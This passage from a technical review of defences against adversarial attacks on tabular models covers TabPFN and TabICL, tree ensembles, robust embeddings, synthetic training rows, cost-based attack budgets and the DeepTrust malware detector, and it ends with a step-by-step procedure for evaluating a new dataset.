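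The FT-Transformer is a newer model that applies attention to both numerical and categorical columns. Attack benchmarks such as *TabAttackBench* (2025) now include it, but there is little good evidence on training it adversarially. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that adversarial training produced large gains on Lending Club and modest ones on Prosper, but their test attacks probably targeted a different model.

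### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on many synthetic tables. To use one, a lender supplies past loans and their outcomes as context, along with a new application. The model predicts the new loan's outcome without any change to its weights.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2025 study that shares several researchers with TabularBench, attacked both models with CAA at the usual budget of 0.5. It used contexts of up to 10,000 rows and left out the botnet and malware data, which exceed the models' limit of 500 columns. The attack lowered TabPFN's accuracy on bad loans from 59.7% to 9.0%, and on phishing addresses from 97.1% to 25.2%. Even these accuracies under attack may be too high, because extending the evolutionary search from 50 to 200 generations on the phishing data more than halved both models' robust accuracy.

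A second group found the same weakness in network intrusion detectors. Their paper, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also compared the attack with random noise of the same budget. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the attack changed TabPFN's answer on up to 54 percentage points more rows than noise did. But on another dataset, at the largest budget, noise changed TabICL's answer almost as often as the attack did. Some of what looks like adversarial vulnerability can therefore be sensitivity to any change.

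### Changing the context instead of the weights

The 2025 study compared two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning is the closest equivalent of Madry-style training. The program treats part of the context as queries, attacks them, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered rows. Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the context rows instead. Its objective is

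$$\min_{\delta^*}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(h(x+\delta \mid X_c+\delta^*,\, Y_c,\, \theta),\; y\big)\right]$$

where X_c and Y_c are the context rows and their labels, δ* is the defender's change to the context, and δ is the attacker's change to the query. The program approximates this objective as follows.

1. It splits the context rows into five parts.
2. It attacks selected rows in one part, with the other four parts as the model's context and a budget of 0.3.
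3. It puts the altered rows into the context in place of the originals and keeps their correct labels.
4. It moves on to the next part, so each new attack faces a context that already contains altered rows.
5. After all five parts, it makes a new split and repeats the process, for up to 20 rounds.

Every attack starts from the original row, so repeated changes can't add up to more than 0.3. The finished context includes disguised bad loans labelled "bad", which gives the model examples of disguises.

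The table gives robust accuracy under CAA, in per cent. HELOC, a dataset the study added, contains the credit histories of homeowners.

| Model | Defence | Credit | Phishing | Hospital | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 0.3 |
| | Fine-tuning against CAPGD | 12.8 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 0.2 |
| | Fine-tuning against CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 0.1 |
| | Context altered by CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
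| | Context altered by CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 35.4 |
| TabICL | None | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 10.9 |
| | Fine-tuning against CAPGD | 4.3 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 0.1 |
| | Fine-tuning against CAA | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 | 7.2 |
| | Context altered by CAPGD | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 | 10.8 |
| | Context altered by CAA | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 | 40.8 |

Contexts altered by CAA produce large gains on all four datasets, and the gains don't come from flagging more rows. Judging from the published precision and recall, false-alarm rates rise by at most about three percentage points. The AUC falls by at most 0.013.

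The gains depend heavily on using the same attack for training and testing. With a context altered by CAPGD, TabPFN detects 94.7% of phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA. By contrast, many of the ordinary networks in TabularBench did much better under CAA after training against PGD. Nobody has tested whether a context altered by CAA resists attacks other than CAA and CAPGD, the gradient-based part of CAA.

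Fine-tuning did badly, though the study gave it a fairly short trial. The study's pseudocode updates the weights once for each part of the context, so 20 rounds with five parts would make 100 updates, at a learning rate of one millionth. Even so, fine-tuning TabICL against CAPGD cut its recall on the hospital data from 75.5% to 54.6%.

The study also includes a proof that the context converges, assuming that replacing a row with its attacked version lowers the expected loss under attack on held-out data. That is close to assuming that the defence works, so the experiments are better evidence.

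An attacker who can tamper with the context rows can undo a defence that depends on them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* gave 10 of 2,000 context rows a shared trigger pattern and the label "benign". TabPFN then classified 95.9% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as benign in one dataset, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. Choosing only genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the other class did no systematic harm. Cruder corruption can also be fairly harmless. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), an attack called boundary poisoning lowered TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets only from 0.854 to 0.843.

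### Adversarial pre-training

It would be more convenient if a developer could pretrain one robust model and everybody else could use it with an ordinary, unaltered context. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that this is possible in a simplified setting. Each task has two classes that follow bell curves. The transformer sees N clean labelled examples and has to classify an altered query. After adversarial pre-training on T tasks, a deep enough model's error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error under attack by an amount of order

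$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

Standard pre-training leaves a permanent gap, even with unlimited data, except in special cases such as independent features with equal variances.

The difference lies in how the model weighs features. If the features are independent, the best rule without an attack weights each one by its signal (the class average) divided by its variance. The best rule under attack adds a constant τ, which grows with the attacker's budget, to every variance. Consider one feature with a signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another with a signal of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, their weights are 1 and 10, so the model relies equally on both, although an attacker can erase the second signal with a change of 0.1. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.1, so the model relies almost entirely on the first. Adversarial pre-training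 teaches the transformer to apply this correction to tasks it has never seen.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers on image classes absent from pre-training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Kumano did not test the method on tables and says its usefulness at the scale of modern foundation models is unknown.

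Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) use "robust" in a different sense in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*. They searched for kinds of synthetic dataset on which TabPFN did worse than the best of several ordinary models, then trained it on more of them. After training on about 90,000 extra datasets, TabPFN ranked higher on two benchmarks. The adversary here chooses whole datasets, and the evaluation uses unaltered rows, so the results don't show whether this training protects against an applicant who edits a loan application.

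### Why decision trees need a different method

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000. Raising an income from 38,000 to 39,000 doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero, and at the threshold itself the output jumps. PGD therefore has no useful gradient for decision trees, or for random forests and boosted trees, which combine many of them. These models still need protection, because CAA can search without gradients. In the 2025 study, it cut XGBoost's accuracy on bad loans from 67.9% to 10.3%.

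Tree-specific defences take the attacker into account when choosing each split. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general framework for this, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) added the cost to the attacker of changing each column. Exact solutions can take too much computation, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), so many methods use approximations.

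The training loop can also work on trees if another search replaces PGD. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) did this for boosted trees that detect card fraud. The search changes values a fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time or the stolen card, and keeps changes that lower the fraud score. The program then updates the columns calculated from those values, such as the number of purchases on the card in the past 24 hours, and continues training on the altered transactions. The method prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by 4% to 7% without an attack.

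### Passing robustness to trees through embeddings

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, trained a neural network under attack and used its first layer to protect tree-based models. They measure the attacker's budget in dollars and add up the cost of each change to get the cost of an attack. In their fraud data, a new email address costs $0.12 at one provider and $50 at another, while a stolen Visa card costs $20.

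An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a category, such as an email provider. In their three-stage method, Kireev and colleagues sort numerical columns into ten bins, so every column becomes categorical and has embeddings.

1. **Learning the embeddings.** The program alternates between training the embeddings Q on attacked rows and training the rest of the network on clean rows. As the later layers never train on attacked rows, the embeddings have to provide the robustness.
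2. **Merging.** The program replaces embeddings that lie very close together with their average. A tree can put a threshold between two numbers however close they are, so similar embeddings alone would not protect it.
3. **Training the tree.** A standard library such as LightGBM trains on the merged embeddings in the usual way.

In symbols, the embeddings solve

$$\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(Qx',\theta^*(Q)),\,y\big)\right],\qquad \theta^*(Q)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(Qx,\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

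where x′ is any altered row within the attacker's budget and θ the weights of the later layers. The search for x′ is a version of PGD called Cat-PGD. It allows mixtures of categories, as long as the shares add up to 1 and the total cost stays within the budget. The final tests use a slower search that produces only real categories.

If two email providers share a merged embedding, the tree treats them the same, and a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent, before and after the change to robust embeddings.

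| Data and budget | Random forest | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments, $10 | 83.6 / 48.0 → 81.0 / 81.0 | 81.2 / 53.9 → 79.3 / 78.5 | 76.5 / 51.1 → 76.1 / 72.0 |
| Bank account applications, $1 | 72.3 / 42.8 → 65.8 / 65.8 | 74.1 / 49.2 → 68.1 / 67.5 | 74.4 / 48.2 → 67.2 / 67.2 |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 78.0 / 55.2 → 73.4 / 66.7 | 83.1 / 69.9 → 79.6 / 72.5 | 83.3 / 71.7 → 79.7 / 71.9 |

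The method works best on the payment data, where the forest gains 33 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy. On the simulated purchases, CatBoost gains 0.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy.

A forest whose clean and robust accuracy are identical probably ignores nearly every change within the attacker's budget. Deleting the columns that the attacker can edit would be a simpler way to get that result. Kireev and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the embeddings add beyond deleting the columns. They did test random embeddings with the same merging step on the bank data, using boosted trees with one split each. Robust accuracy was 44.7% with random embeddings, 70.9% with the learned embeddings and 53.3% with embeddings from ordinary adversarial training. Without merging, all three were below 50%.

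The embeddings are "universal" across model types but not across datasets, because each table has its own columns and costs. Within one dataset, accuracy depends somewhat on which network the embeddings come from. On the bank data, embeddings from an FT-Transformer gave LightGBM 71.4% clean and robust accuracy, a few points more than embeddings from TabNet did.

Robust embeddings also helped a TabNet whose other layers had trained only on clean data. On the payment data, they raised its robust accuracy from 40.1% to 61.9%. Training the whole network with Cat-PGD raised it further, to 72.6%, and preserved more clean accuracy. Passing altered rows from one model to another looks less promising, since it gave Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware detector almost no protection.

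### Evidence from other datasets and research groups

HELOC tests whether the benchmark's findings hold on new data. The 2025 study adversarially trained all five architectures on it, with the following results in per cent.

| Network | Recall, standard training | Recall, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 71.4 | 70.3 | 2.4 |
| RLN | 69.4 | 90.1 | 24.5 |
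| VIME | 71.4 | 74.9 | 10.2 |
| STG | 43.4 | 88.8 | 15.1 |
| TabNet | 72.9 | 100 | 100 |

TabTransformer and RLN did very well on Lending Club loans, where they kept about 70% and 63% accuracy under attack. On HELOC, TabTransformer has almost no protection. RLN may have gained some, since the study doesn't give either network's robust accuracy before adversarial training, but its jump in recall suggests that it also flags more good borrowers. The Lending Club result therefore doesn't carry over even to another credit dataset. VIME is weak on both. STG gains recall on HELOC after losing it on the loan and hospital data, so its failures there aren't part of a consistent pattern.

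TabNet puts every HELOC applicant in the same class. The published metrics imply that about 46% of applicants belong to the critical class, so severe class imbalance can't be the cause this time.

The 2025 study trained its defences with a budget of 0.3 and cites TabularBench as the standard it followed, but the 2023 version of the benchmark study gave about 0.016, so it is unclear which budget TabularBench used. If its networks trained at 0.3, they trained against changes more than half as large as those in the tests. A budget too large for the data would then be a more plausible cause of collapse.

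The best outside evidence on TabNet, from Kireev and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They trained TabNet with Cat-PGD on three fraud datasets after balancing the classes.

| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 79.0 | 74.9 | 40.1 | 72.6 |
| Bank account applications | 75.5 | 70.9 | 48.3 | 70.4 |
| Simulated card purchases | 83.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 72.6 |

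A network that always gave the same answer would score 50% on balanced data, so none of these networks collapsed. TabNet can therefore undergo adversarial training without collapsing, although on the simulated purchases it loses 10 points of clean accuracy and gains only two under attack. These experiments differ from TabularBench in their data, class balance, column encoding and attack, so they don't show which difference prevented collapse.

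Training was less stable at large budgets. With a $100 budget on the payment data, robust accuracy rose from 51.5% after one pass through the data to 61.2% after 15, then fell to 52.1% after 30. Kireev and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting and dealt with it by stopping training earlier. But they report only robust accuracy for these runs, and a network that had started giving every row the same label would also score close to 50%.

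## Which changes to the training procedure help?

Adding synthetic rows to the training data improves adversarial training the most, but the same rows can restore one network's accuracy and destroy another's. Changing the attack used in training helps most when the new attack matches what real attackers can do and afford. There is much less evidence about changes to the loss function.

### Synthetic rows

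For TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues produced about 100 synthetic rows for every real one. Each training batch held equal numbers of real and synthetic rows. In adversarial training, PGD altered half of each group, so only a quarter of the batch was real, unaltered rows. All tests used real rows.

The table shows the results of adversarial training on the credit data. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and then the robust accuracy, in per cent. TabNet is missing because it nearly always collapsed.

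| Synthetic rows | STG | VIME | TabTransformer | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 12.1 | 35 / 10.4 | 45 / 70.3 | 39 / 63.0 |
| CTGAN | 58 / 81.2 | 53 / 76.8 | 54 / 78.5 | 46 / 54.3 |
| TVAE | 39 / 67.8 | 39 / 66.1 | 40 / 66.5 | 38 / 64.3 |
| GOGGLE | 40 / 68.2 | 29 / 53.2 | 35 / 60.5 | 36 / 32.0 |
| TableGAN | 33 / 60.1 | 30 / 53.7 | 34 / 56.4 | 38 / 47.9 |
| WGAN | 33 / 59.7 | 33 / 53.0 | 40 / 62.8 | 36 / 40.2 |
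| Cutmix | 14 / 36.2 | 29 / 52.9 | 44 / 71.0 | 29 / 47.0 |

With CTGAN, STG's robust accuracy rises from 12.1% to 81.2%, but the network refuses 63% of all applicants. Out of 1,000 applications, it refuses 167 of the 201 bad loans and 462 of the 799 good ones. Adversarial training accounts for part of this rise, since STG with standard training on the same CTGAN loans has the same false-alarm rate but a robust accuracy of only 59.5%. A more useful comparison for a lender is between the WGAN version and plain STG, which has neither synthetic loans nor adversarial training. The WGAN version offers a modest gain for much more work, lowering the false-alarm rate from 36% to 33% and raising robust accuracy from 53.6% to 59.7%.

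VIME's improvement is more convincing. With Cutmix, its robust accuracy is 2.0% after standard training and 52.9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training without synthetic loans gives 10.4%, so the large gain requires combining the two. The combination also refuses fewer good loans, and its AUC is only 0.012 lower than with adversarial training alone.

RLN mostly does worse when trained with synthetic loans. Those from GOGGLE cut its robust accuracy from 63.0% to 32.0% and barely reduce false alarms. On phishing addresses, however, synthetic data from GOGGLE raises RLN's robust accuracy from 56.2% to 66.1% without changing its 9% false-alarm rate. Simonetto and colleagues also conclude that no source of synthetic data is best everywhere. Cutmix, the simplest source, gave the most robust network in seven of their 20 combinations of dataset and architecture.

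The recommendation to use CTGAN for clean accuracy is based only on recall. With standard training on the credit data, CTGAN lowers the AUC of all four networks in the table. CTGAN oversamples rare categories during its own training, so it may generate too many bad loans and make the networks more likely to refuse loans.

Adding synthetic rows to adversarial training can also destroy a network's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. On the botnet data, VIME flags all traffic when its training includes rows from CTGAN or TVAE, which gives it 100% robust accuracy but 0.7% overall accuracy. This happens with both standard and adversarial training. After standard training, the AUC is still 0.972 with CTGAN and 0.950 with TVAE, so a new threshold might repair those networks. After adversarial training, the AUCs are 0.741 and 0.727. On the hospital data, RLN has an AUC of 0.862 after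 standard training on a mixture of real and CTGAN rows, but 0.425 after adversarial training on the same mixture.

On the botnet data, Cutmix, WGAN and TableGAN cause no such failures in models other than TabNet. Adversarially trained RLN detects 388 of the 407 botnet rows with no false alarms when Cutmix is used, compared with 396 rows and about 42 false alarms without it.

### Valid changes and extra columns

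TabularBench trains against plain PGD. Simonetto and colleagues instead used only valid adversarial rows in their 2021 retraining experiments, then attacked the networks with four times the budget used to make those rows. They also tried adding columns that make valid changes harder to find. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Defence | Credit, CPGD | Credit, MOEVA | Botnet, MOEVA |
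|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Retraining on CPGD's rows | 8.8 | 94.9 | not tested |
| Retraining on MOEVA's rows | 2.7 | 85.2 | 0.8 |
| Added columns | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |

Training on rows generated by MOEVA protects a network better than training on CPGD's, even against CPGD itself. But on the credit network, these defences mainly slow MOEVA down. It reached a success rate of 84% after 12 generations against the undefended network and after about 100 against the defended ones.

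Each added column depends on two existing columns that an attacker can change:

$$f_e(x) = (x_1 \ge \bar{x}_1)\;\oplus\;(x_2 \ge \bar{x}_2)$$

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the training averages, and ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of the two comparisons is true. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 75,000. An applicant who requests 16,000 on an income of 70,000 has a 1 in the new column, because only the request is above average. Lowering the request to 14,500 makes both comparisons false, so the new column must change to 0. An attack that leaves it at 1 produces an invalid row.

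CPGD fails completely because the new column has no useful gradient, but MOEVA doesn't need one. The test may also overstate how well this defence works. If the distance limit covers the added columns, flipping one adds a distance of 1, which could exceed the whole limit even though the flip takes a real applicant no effort.

Combining retraining with the added columns helps a little. On the credit network, MOEVA succeeded on 82.0% of rows after retraining alone and 77.4% after both. Random forests benefited much more. On the credit forest, retraining cut MOEVA's success from 41.5% to 3.9%, and the combination cut it to 0.8%. On the malware forest, retraining hardly helped (39.3% to 37.7%), while the added columns reduced success to 28.5%.

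### Budgets in money

A fraudster cares more about what a change costs than about how far it moves a row. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore limited the total monetary cost of the changes in the training attack. Raising a number can have a different price from lowering it. In a categorical column, the attack may move part of the way to another category for part of the price, as in Cat-PGD. Switching to any other category in the column is priced as the cheapest switch, so the training attack can make at least every change that a real attacker could afford.

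They also gave each row its own budget:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \max(0,\; g(x) - \tau)$$

where g(x) is what the attacker gains if the row gets through and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. If τ is $100, a fraudulent payment of $2,000 has a budget of $1,900, while one of $80 has none. Training then concentrates on the rows where an attack would pay.

Kireev and colleagues compared these defences with a much simpler one, which zeroes out every column that the attacker can change. An attacker who stays within the assumed limits cannot fool such a model, so a more elaborate defence is worth using only if it is more accurate on ordinary rows.

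| Data | Accuracy with all columns | Accuracy without the attackable columns |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On the Twitter data, removing the columns lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence and didn't train one. On the payments data, training with the same budget for every row worked against attackers who spent no more than that budget. But with a $30 budget, it reduced accuracy so much that removing the columns was better.

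Adversarial training with fixed budgets gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on the home loans, and at one setting it raised the attacker's average profit. Budgets based on profit worked better. With τ at $1 million, they reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. They also performed about as well as fixed budgets against attackers with a fixed sum to spend, so Kireev and colleagues recommend them when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

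### Categories and yes/no columns

In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) turn the search over categories into a continuous problem that can be solved using gradients. They report that this makes ordinary adversarial training practical for purely categorical data. However, Simonetto and colleagues point out that methods of this kind ignore relations between columns and have been tested only on categorical datasets.

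Android malware detectors often use yes/no columns, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) adapts adversarial training to a dataset with 1,461,078 such columns.

1. The program uses each batch m times in a row and reduces the number of passes through the data accordingly, so training takes about as many weight updates as usual.
2. After each update, it selects columns, either at random or by the size of their gradients, and flips them in the harmful direction. It can avoid changes that would break the app, such as removing a permission that the app needs.
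3. If more than k columns now differ from the original, it undoes some of the changes at random.
4. It keeps the accumulated changes for the next update, and even for the next batch, whereas Madry-style training starts a new search each time.

DeepTrust, which combines two networks trained this way, won a 2025 competition that allowed at most 1% false alarms. The runner-up, SecSVM, is a linear model that spreads its weights evenly over many columns. The table shows, in per cent, the false-alarm rate and the share of malware caught when an attacker may change up to 0, 25, 50 or 100 columns.

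| Detector | False alarms | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, standard training | 0.4 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Same network, m = 2, k = 75 | 1.1 | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepTrust's weaker network, m = 2, k = 75 | 0.4 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepTrust's stronger network, m = 10, k = 100 | 1.7 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepTrust | 1.0 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |
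| SecSVM | 0.4 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

Some of the gain from adversarial training may come from flagging more apps. The weaker network uses the same adversarial settings as the network in the second row, but its false alarm rate is only 0.4%, and it is hardly more robust than the network with standard training. The two adversarially trained networks also have different layers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

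Strong settings can also make a network miss more unaltered malware. In the tests behind the second row, recall on unaltered malware fell below 50% when m was 10 and k was 75 or 100. DeepTrust's stronger network uses m = 10 and k = 100 and still catches 80.2%. It has different layers, and during training it randomly switches off 70% of its units. It also learns from softened labels, each the average of the true label and a random forest's score. If the forest gives a malicious app 0.7, the network's target is 0.85 instead of 1. Any of these differences might have prevented the drop in recall.

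DeepTrust flags an app if the stronger of its two networks scores it at 0.78 or more, or if the weaker one scores it at 0.5 or more. It also flags any remaining app that the stronger network scores at 0.5 or more, unless an anomaly detector finds the app unusual. When attackers make 100 changes to an app, DeepTrust catches more malware than the stronger network alone, with fewer false alarms. But the attacker sees only the final score, which comes sometimes from one network and sometimes from the other. An attack aimed at both networks at once might evade detection more often.

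Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this success to combining networks that represent the data very differently, but two rows of their supporting results are probably swapped. The simpler combinations they tested in effect flag an app whenever either network would, so a combination can never flag fewer apps than one of its members. Yet one combination has a reported recall of 82.2% on unaltered malware, while one of its members has 84.2%. Swapping its results with those of the neighbouring combination removes the contradiction, but then the most dissimilar pair no longer has the best result.

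### Columns calculated from other columns

Melo and colleagues' card-fraud system, developed at the company Feedzai, recalculates columns such as a card's number of recent purchases instead of changing them directly. Changing such a count directly from 5 to 12 would require changing the times of several other transactions. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the attack cuts the current purchase from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150.

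Changing the time of a purchase is harder, because different transactions then fall within the past hour or day. Recalculating all the affected values would be too slow, so the system estimates them. For a busy merchant it looks up the usual value at that hour, and for a single card it uses a regression model. Melo and colleagues dropped the columns that these models estimated badly, with no significant loss of performance.

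They based the cost of each change on interviews with fraud experts, using a scale on which all the changes together cost 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Disguise the network | 3 |
| Disguise the location | 4 |
| Shift the time | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use a new card number | 33 |
| Use an entirely different card | 49 |

A larger training budget didn't always give a more robust model. Boosted trees trained with a budget of 65 were about as robust as those trained with 82, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change. Trees trained with a budget of 30, which rules out new cards, resisted small attacks better than trees trained with larger budgets. Altering only 5% of the fraudulent transactions in the training set led to similar robustness as altering larger shares, which brought faster progress at first but lowered performance on unaltered transactions.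 The experiments used about 34 million online transactions, so they show that the method is practical at scale, but they included no neural networks and so don't show how a network would respond to it.

### The loss and the schedule

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for images, separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(x),y) + \beta \max_{x'} D\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\right]$$

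The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered row x. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction by replacing x with an allowed row x′. A constant prediction makes the second term zero, so TRADES can still push a network towards giving every row the same prediction if β is large. Xu and colleagues report that TRADES works on categorical data. TabularBench doesn't include TRADES, so it is unclear whether the method would have prevented the collapses there.

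Another option is to start with a small ε and raise it gradually. The best evidence comes from Shaeiri and colleagues, whose digit classifiers couldn't learn at a large ε from random weights but could after training at a smaller one. This should help a tabular network that fails because ε is too large at the start. It is less likely to help TabNet, which also collapses with standard training. TabularBench's published results don't compare a fixed ε with a rising one.

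Class weights make mistakes on the critical class count for more. If those mistakes count w times as much, a well-fitted network gives a row with a true probability p of being critical the score

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

DeepTrust's networks give malicious apps a weight of 8.5 during training, on data with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. In ordinary training, this has much the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.105, because a score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of about 10.5% that an app is malicious. The weight may do more in adversarial training by stopping harmless apps from dominating the network's updates, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues didn't compare networks trained with and without it. Such a comparison should use the same false-alarm rate for both.

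### A procedure for a new dataset

1. Decide what an attacker could change, and set ε from that. Suppose borrowers might overstate their income by 5,000 on a scale from 0 to 200,000 and reduce their request by 1,000 on a scale from 1,000 to 40,000. After scaling, these changes are 0.025 and 0.026, so an L2 budget of 0.036 covers both. A switch from a 36-month to a 60-month loan needs separate treatment, because it changes a 0/1 column by 1. If the budget is in money, a cautious estimate of the attacker's costs is enough, since a model that withstands cheap attacks also withstands the same attacks at a higher price.

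2. Train a model without the columns that an attacker can change. If it is nearly as accurate as the full model, use it and stop here.

3. Train the full network with several random seeds, both in the standard way and adversarially. Five runs of each would show whether a collapse is typical or bad luck. Add synthetic rows as a separate experiment, and try Cutmix first because it needs no trained generator.

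4. Check the AUC and MCC of every run on unaltered validation rows. If the AUC is close to that of standard training but the MCC is near 0, the threshold is probably wrong. If the AUC has fallen a long way, a new threshold won't save the network, and the next thing to try is a smaller ε or different synthetic rows.

5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and reset every network's threshold to match it, including the networks with standard training.

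6. Attack each finished network, at its new threshold, with a search that obeys the rules of the data. CAA suits tables with known relations between columns. For botnet traffic, FENCE is another option, and Dyrmishi and colleagues count it among the attacks that handle the most types of constraint. The attack should also take account of any defence around the network, as Dyrmishi and colleagues advise in their review, so a system like DeepTrust needs an attack that targets all its parts. Lengthen the search until robust accuracy stops falling, then repeat the test with a larger ε in case the estimate in the first step was too low.
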